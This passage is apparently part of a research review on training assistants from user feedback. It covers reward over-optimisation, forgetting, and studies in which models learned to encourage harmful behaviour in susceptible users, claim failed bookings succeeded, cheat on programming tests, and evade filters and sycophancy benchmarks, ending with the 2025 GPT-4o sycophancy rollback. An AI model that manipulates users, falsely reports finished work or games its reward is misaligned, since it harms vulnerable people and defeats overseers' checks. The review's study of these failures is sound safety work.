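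Kongsilp built a third version that scores a reaction only if it first classifies the reaction as a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%. The drop is partly because Kongsilp drew on the second version's failures to design the third, and the guide used to label the third version's training data contained an example almost identical to one of those failures.

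Four of the five models that used the third version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for models that used true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but in an earlier experiment models with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would help test this explanation.

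Across the 97 two-week runs in which the model learned at least once, a larger share of failed attempts among its lessons tended to go with a lower final score. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces almost nothing but failures to learn from. It also partly reflects differences between the judges, and was −0.61 without the true-outcome runs.

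The first night provides better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 models that used a reaction reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything. A single failure can make up most of a model's training when the model has learned from little else.

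### When customers can't see the result

A second set of runs used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the assistant changes flight bookings and shop orders in a database that the simulated customer can't see. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The reaction reader correctly recognised that the customer was satisfied, so the assistant learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded.

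About 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. After 30 days, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on customers' reactions completed 4% of the exam tasks, down from 23%. Models trained on true outcomes also got worse overall, falling to 13%, but with only three runs of each kind, the difference between the two could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the models trained on true outcomes all finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions averaged 2%.

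This problem is more basic than mistaking politeness for approval, because even interpreting the customer's reactions perfectly can't recover information the customer never had. The same problem arises when someone asks an assistant for medical or legal advice and can't tell whether the answer is right.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. Unlike the others, the true-outcome judge gave no retries, so the retries and the DPO training may account for part of its advantage.

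### When training makes a judge less accurate

A judge that is accurate at first can become unreliable, because training changes the answers it assesses. This can lead to over-optimisation, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied systematically in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then trained language models to score highly on the smaller ones. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the large one's scores rose and then fell.

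Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a formula that helps to explain this. For a small update, the change in true quality is approximately

ΔJ_true ≈ η E[R_true(c, y) A_judge(c, y)]

where η is a small positive number, R_true is an answer's real quality, and A_judge is its advantage according to the judge. The average E covers the answers that the model gives now. Suppose it gives four answers equally often, and the judge's advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the real qualities are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average product is 0.5 and training helps. If they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, it is −0.5 and training does harm. The formula ignores the effects of shared weights, but it shows why a judge's accuracy on last month's answers isn't enough.

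Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, found that a judge became less accurate in this way during training. They trained a 27-billion-weight model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. The judge, another language model, used the results of 100 real experiments to predict how well each proposal would work. It ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time after 16 training steps, but only 37% of the time by step 128, which is worse than guessing.

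The remedy was to carry out some of the proposals that the judge rated most highly and give the judge the results. With four such refreshes, its accuracy was still 61% at step 128. For example, the judge had wrongly predicted that a change to the training of a small model called NanoChat would help. With a fixed judge, the change's share of the NanoChat proposals rose from 30% to 79%. After a real test exposed the mistake, the share fell to 8%. Choosing proposals to test at random worked much less well, because it often missed the errors that training was about to reinforce. A company that learns from user ratings could similarly ask experts to check the answers that its reward model scores highest.

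Retraining the reward model may not repair a policy that has already exploited it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which they collected new preferences, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. As in the 2023 study, a larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. The retrained reward model became more accurate each round, although the gains shrank after the third. The best approach was to keep the preferences from all the rounds and restart the policy from its original checkpoint each round. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. The policies had only 410 million weights, but Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Restarting protects against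 this but requires repeating the training.

The kind of feedback the judge learns from also affects how soon over-optimisation begins. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. When the judge learned only from the expert's scores, the model over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every refresh. Judges trained on the expert's written reasoning stayed reliable for much longer. With these judges, the model improved about 80% as much as it did when the expert graded everything, using up to 20 times fewer expert assessments. Human experts may be less consistent than a language model, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

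Reward models can quickly become unreliable in other media too. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator moved beyond the range in which a fixed reward model was reliable after only a few hundred updates. *CoRe* addressed this by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos.

Retraining the judge sometimes isn't enough, according to Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a model with 35 billion weights to write replies as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling test fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. When the same kind of model trained on fiction, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".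 (A verbal habit also spread across several OpenAI models, as the section on incidents describes.)

In their method, Dynalize, another language model reads a sample of answers every five steps, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes penalties for them. The reward becomes

R = R_model − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

With the penalties, the model finished at 3.80 on the counselling test. When the researchers instead retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, training still produced reward hacking. Penalties can also target a pattern that is harmless in a single reply. No user would complain about one "Okay", so ratings of individual answers are unlikely to stop it from spreading.

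A judge that keeps adapting needs information from outside the training process. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a model that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. User feedback provides such information about what users can check themselves, but it did little to correct the assistant whose customers couldn't see the database.

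### Forgetting old skills

An accurate reward doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting, though reinforcement learning seems to cause less of it than imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with seven billion weights on picking up a can. They trained some copies of each model with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and others to imitate correct examples. At the same level of success on the new task, the copies trained by imitation had lost much more of their performance on unrelated tests.

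This is because a task often has several correct answers, and reinforcement learning tends to favour those the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.6 and two correct answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, gives B a probability of 0.75 and C a probability of 0.25. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.92. If the model is instead trained to imitate examples that all use C, the probability of C rises to 1 and the divergence is 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has changed more. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradients lead to the policy closest to the starting one that always answers correctly.

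The KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model would forget, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. On-policy data kept the divergence small. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, worked about as well as GRPO. These results are one reason for a live service to train on fresh conversations instead of old logs, although the experiments didn't cover methods that reuse slightly outdated data.

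*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that, in the same language model that Shenfeld and colleagues used, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities than imitation did, but learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence didn't fully predict the forgetting.

The customer-service runs show that on-policy data doesn't fully prevent forgetting. The models that learned from true outcomes trained only on their own successful conversations. About three quarters of these were about airlines, because the small models succeeded more often there. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone-support tasks, which it never practised. Telephone-support performance fell in all six such runs. The tests were small, but the same problem could plausibly affect any service that trains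 on its successes, since most of the training data would come from tasks it already does well.

Large robot models have done better. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, taught vision-language-action models one simulated task after another, using GRPO and adapters. On one set of tasks, the final success rate was 81.2%, compared with 85.8% for a model trained on all the tasks together, and the measured forgetting was 0.3 percentage points. Forgetting increased considerably when the researchers removed the large pre-trained model, the adapter or the on-policy training. The rewards came from a simulator that could reliably check whether the robot had succeeded, so the experiment provides little evidence about forgetting when feedback is unreliable.

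Replaying old material is another common remedy. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned six collections of facts in turn. After five later updates, it retained 19.3% of its recall of the first collection. When half of each update's material came from earlier collections, it retained 84.8%, but it learned new facts less well.

### Losing the ability to learn

After many updates, a network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that this loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets neurons that contribute little.

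In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for plasticity loss in language models with between five million and 314 million weights. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens of each language at a time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it. At first, training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese faster. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, though the slowdown started later in larger models. Three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of language aren't the only cause.

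The number of language blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent individual tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore postpones the decline by about 77%. For a model with seven billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about nine trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation from models less than a twentieth of that size.

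Learning can remain useful after a measurable decline begins. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than the formula would allow, and Thinking Machines Lab still had no trouble teaching it mathematics with reinforcement learning. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a model with half a billion weights was trained on three tasks in turn, with 20 passes over each, and the later tasks were only mildly harder to learn.

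A more immediate obstacle in reinforcement learning is that a model stops exploring once it becomes too sure of its answers. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the same policy, its answers became less varied, which helps explain why better reward models couldn't help.

### What is known about larger models

The year-long decay and the collapses after polite reactions occurred in models with at most 1.7 billion weights. Kongsilp acknowledges that a larger model may judge its own work better, but it wouldn't necessarily recognise polite dissatisfaction. The model that labelled reactions for the third reader had 32 billion weights, and it still classed about half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval. A larger model also wouldn't change whether a customer can see the database.

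Over-optimisation is the effect with the best evidence from larger models, since it appeared in the models with 27 and 35 billion weights as well as in Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers can control it to some extent when they can check the model's work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a long reinforcement learning run for two large models in which confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts. The developers removed exploitable tasks beforehand, audited attempts during training, and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. The figure excludes any hacking that the audits missed, and a chatbot's conversations are much harder to audit than tasks with a known goal.

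There is less evidence about forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues write that they don't know whether the link between forgetting and KL divergence holds for the largest models. The evidence on loss of plasticity in deployed models is mostly extrapolation.

Cursor's frequent updates to Composer come closest to a long-run test of a large model on real users. But Cursor has published only one A/B test, which can't show whether updates still help after many rounds or start to undo earlier gains.

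## Theory and simulation: rewards that can be won by influencing the user

In the simulations of a year of nightly updates, the assistant changed but its customers' standards didn't. Real people's standards do change, partly because of the systems they use, and this gives a model another way to earn a high reward:

1. The reward comes from a person, who rates an answer, clicks on a link or comes back the next day.
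2. The model's answers can change that person's beliefs, mood, expectations and habits, and so the person's reactions.
3. Some answers will therefore raise the reward by changing the person instead of helping.

For example, an assistant that helps customers fix their printers could get better ratings by getting more printers to work, or by convincing customers that their printers are nearly beyond repair, so that they feel grateful for any help. Training on the ratings would reinforce either approach. This can happen without the model planning or wanting to manipulate anyone, as long as it sometimes gives a gloomy diagnosis and gets slightly better ratings when it does.

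Influence can be good, as when a teacher changes what students enjoy and believe, but a reward based on people's reactions doesn't separate that kind of influence from manipulation.

### Systems that change their own users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender can change who uses it, for example by driving moderate readers away with inflammatory articles. It can also change what its readers like, since people who have seen a false story before tend to find it more believable.

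Either change can look like progress. Suppose a recommender correctly predicts 90% of clicks by readers with extreme views and 60% of those by moderate readers, and each group supplies half of the clicks. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If all the moderate readers leave, its accuracy rises to 90%, although its predictions have not improved.

Whether a system learns to cause such changes depends on how developers train it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating represents changing the users to gain more reward later. It lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating earns an average of 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should still defect, and learners that used REINFORCE with a discount of zero almost always did.

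The researchers then added a tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this method, cooperation often spread, even though each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward. The selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

A company could create the same pressure by accident if it gave several checkpoints to different groups of users for a month and kept the one whose users were happiest at the end. It may select the checkpoint that changed its users most, even if training used only ratings of single answers. The pressure would be weaker with few candidates, since cooperation spread most in large populations of learners.

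Some learners cooperated even without selection. In three of five Q-learning runs, also with a discount of zero, the learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the rewards of its earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. With selection among 20 learners, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The researchers built the readers' reactions to articles into the simulation, so it shows that selection can exploit such reactions but not how strong they are in real readers.

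To fix this, the researchers rotated the learners among separate groups of users, so that no learner stayed with any group long enough to benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the recommender.

### When influence changes the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which version of a person a system should satisfy when it can change that person's preferences. In one of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one gets a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. Say that leaving Bob alone earns 0. The total for three conspiracy theories depends on who does the scoring:

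| Who scores | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he has become | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A recommender trained on clicks uses something like the first row, because it adds up reactions as they occur. Without discounting, the total reward from influencing Bob is zero after two steps and positive from the third. With a discount of 0.9, the three rewards add up to −100 + 90 + 81 = 71, so the total is still positive. With a discount of 0.5, they add up to −25, and further steps would never bring the total above zero.

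Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, training over a long enough horizon will favour causing the change.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences is not necessarily safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the company trains its reward model, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him believing them. Retraining the reward model later may not help, because by then Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is.

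Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either permitted influence people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. One rule, for example, allows only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no AI system. In Bob's case, it allows the system only to do nothing.

The numbers alone aren't enough to determine which influence is acceptable, because they could equally apply to someone who hates a first piano lesson and comes to love playing. Many people would want an assistant to encourage that change.

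### Why short-sighted training isn't enough

Developers can remove some incentives to influence people by training the model only on the rating of its current answer. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory would then lower the model's reward by 100 and bring no later gain. The model also couldn't learn a strategy that earns its reward only after ten conversations. But Carroll and colleagues show that this shorter horizon leaves other incentives in place and can even create new ones.

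A clickbait headline, for example, earns a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A system that counts only the immediate click will therefore choose it. A longer horizon discourages this, which is part of why YouTube tried longer horizons.

People also rate an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence its own rating. If a single article converts Bob before he rates it, he gives it +100 instead of −100, so influencing him raises the reward within one step. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on human preferences resembles this case, since people judge answers in retrospect. An assistant that praises a business plan may make the plan's author more confident in it, and so more likely to think the praise was accurate.

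A model can also change what a user believes about the model's work. If it falsely reports that it has finished a task, the user may give it a good rating long before discovering that the task is unfinished.

### A test with simulated users

The main experimental test is from 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on the ratings of simulated users in four settings:

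| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs, and wants support | Encourage it |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Say the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
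| Politics | A user's question hints at a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talked with simulated users for one or two turns each. The researchers had prepared about 128,000 opening situations and never reused one during a run.
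2. Another language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO, the method for unpaired ratings, used these examples to update the weights.

The researchers repeated this with each new version of the model, so the data were always on-policy, and stopped when the ratings no longer rose. Before training, the model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever.

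This happened even though KTO has no special way of searching for new strategies. The researchers suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences between ordinary answers. If a slightly more encouraging answer gets a slightly better rating, the next version of the model starts from that level of encouragement and produces even more encouraging answers.

In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error. They gave good ratings when it claimed that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the failed command. The customers in Kongsilp's simulations also thanked an assistant for work it hadn't done. But in the booking setting, training on the ratings led the model to make false reports that it had rarely, if ever, made before.

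Problematic behaviour also increased considerably in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found similar effects when they trained models to imitate the best-rated conversations instead of using KTO, although training was slower and less reliable. The problem therefore doesn't seem specific to KTO or to one company's models.

### Targeting a few susceptible users

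In the main experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. Williams and colleagues recognised this was unrealistic for therapy, since many people want honest advice. They therefore created a mixed population in which most users were independent and rated responsible answers higher, while the rest were easily influenced and rated encouragement higher. The model could read notes about each user, as if from earlier conversations.

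Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while treating the others properly. It did so because that policy earns the highest average rating. Suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while the others rate them 2 and 8. The average ratings are then:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
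| Caution everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourage only the susceptible 2% | 8.02 |

In an A/B test, the last policy would look slightly better than the second, because average ratings would rise by 0.1 and 98% of users would have nothing to complain about. The main weakness in Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users expose reward hacking is that the users who receive the bad answers are the ones who like them.

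The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the model did not need such an obvious clue to target them. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue was a favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to target people who liked red even faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.

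In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others, who hadn't rewarded the harmful behavior. With less information, the model targeted susceptible users less precisely.

Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, whereas a deployed assistant has the user's messages and perhaps months of saved notes. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate adapter, since the model could adapt to one person's weaknesses without having to suit anyone else.

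Users can also cause harm deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a few people can misuse the feedback channel to change a model's behaviour for everyone.

### Safety tests and filters that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Another checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference at all. The tests contained no sign that the user was susceptible, so they didn't trigger the behaviour.

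The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it did improve the therapy model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

In the other, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that turned the removed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

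In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter had trouble identifying this as deception, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

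Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings, where it removed most of the harmful examples but the model still learned to produce harmful answers. It apparently learned this from borderline answers that passed the filter. If mild encouragement consistently earns better ratings than mild caution, training can push the model towards stronger encouragement even without extreme examples. Developers would therefore have to check both the individual examples and the direction in which the accepted examples together push the model.

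Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering didn't help much either. The therapy model's explanations usually presented its harmful advice as good for the user. In one, a man addicted to methamphetamine was said to need the drug to keep his job. This training hadn't included written reasoning, so learning to give harmful answers had also changed how the model justified them. The researchers had to use an unusually insistent prompt to get detailed explanations, and such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

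### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues describe several limits. The booking tool always failed, which wouldn't happen in a working product. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does. They didn't test real users because repeatedly releasing such models would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

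The ratings also gave the model a much clearer signal than a live product gets from occasional and inconsistent button presses, because the researchers chose the most extreme sixteenths from a complete set of scores. The experiment is strong evidence that a model will learn to exploit a weakness in the ratings when there is one, but weak evidence about how many real people have that weakness. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, volunteers preferred sycophantic advice about their quarrels, which suggests that milder versions of the weakness are common.

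Williams and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The nearest follow-up, though not a direct replication, is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two models with eight billion weights each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, who compared two messages and chose one. The models then learned to imitate the winning messages. In some runs, they also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

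Another language model checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content for each of the two models and found increases in nine of the ten cases. The largest increase was in disinformation in Qwen3-8B's social media posts. After training with the audience's thoughts, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The trained model's posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, one of the largest gains in popularity. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

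Most of the other changes were small in absolute terms. For example, misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The only decrease among the ten cases was in disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while the posts became more popular. Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% with almost no gain in sales, so they can't have helped much to win over buyers. The study supports the general worry but doesn't show that greater success always requires greater dishonesty.

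El and Zou also tested one result with people. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama model's pitch as the one that would make them more likely to buy the product. That is clearly better than chance, so what the model learned from a simulated audience carried over to a real one. But the people's choices were not used to train the model.

### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

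Composer's broken tool calls and unnecessary questions appeared only in the kind of work where they had been rewarded, but some learned misbehaviour spreads further. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a model trained only in the advice setting also told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

Anthropic reported a broader effect in a 2025 study led by Monte MacDiarmid. Its researchers gave models information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) says that models that learned to cheat then misbehaved on tests unrelated to the original tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A possible explanation is that cheating changes the model's general picture of how it behaves, not only its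 approach to programming tests.

Anthropic found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model safety training on a wide range of situations, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model in its training instructions that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so it is less likely to learn that it is a system that breaks rules. The developer removes the permission before releasing the model.

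Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models that had between 7 billion and 120 billion weights. In some runs, they described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them, but all four models generally learned to cheat anyway. In other runs, they taught the models about the cheats beforehand, using about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat in those runs.

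The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests, mostly because of one test in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. The largest model's misbehaviour increased little when the prompt described the cheats. In two of the models, the invented articles alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't have been the only cause.

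OpenAI found a narrower effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests also became more deceptive about its tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less deceptive. Reward hacking can therefore spread to other behaviour, but how far seems to depend on the model and the training.

Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The technique can make a model behave very differently during training and afterwards. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with seven and eight billion weights cheated on nearly every task while the training prompt contained an extra sentence, but almost never after the researchers removed it. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*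 also cites evidence that the technique gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Remedies can also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and code with deliberate security holes. When the insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave almost no harmful answers to standard test questions. When it was told to format its answers to the same questions like code, 22% of them were harmful. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples also still gave harmful answers when prompts contained such cues.

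Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Instructions that resembled the training prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. This happened less when the model trained on its own answers, which is encouraging for reinforcement learning, although these experiments trained models to imitate examples instead of using rewards.

Live feedback creates the conditions for this kind of hidden misbehaviour because it mixes a few bad lessons with many good ones. It also makes inoculation harder. A company can't tell its live assistant that deceiving customers is allowed, so it would have to add the permission to the conversations afterwards. The model would then learn from answers it gave under different instructions, which makes the data partly off-policy.

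## Incident reports: updates that went wrong in public use

The users who rewarded harmful advice in those experiments were simulated, so the experiments can't show whether ratings from real users have ever damaged a real product. Such ratings probably did in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. A year later, OpenAI described a different failure, in which a reward meant for one optional personality led several of its models to keep mentioning goblins.

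### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline. The April 29 entry comes from posts by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which Fortune reported.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides that the model is misbehaving and changes its system prompt late at night |
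| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users have the earlier version again, and paying users are due to follow |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its full explanation |

OpenAI wrote that, besides paying compliments, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

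OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions that software places before every conversation, which it could do quickly without changing the weights. But such changes affect a model's answers less than further training does, as OpenAI later noted in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI then replaced the weights with those of an older checkpoint, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

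According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled the April update back to a late-March version known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained about publicly. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### What caused the flattery

OpenAI scores each answer in reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

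Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two new rewards each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If only one new reward is added, with 30% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.09. If each new reward gets 30%, the main reward has 40%, and the flattering answer leads by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

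OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, some of the flattery came from the prompt and may have disappeared on the Sunday night. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update afterwards concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

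Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings and that GPT-4o then over-optimised against it. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits OpenAI's description. Lambert also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them, so it usually points to a real fault, but a thumbs-up may mostly reflect how the answer made someone feel. Lambert quotes John Schulman's remark that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. This is always the case when users rate their own conversations.

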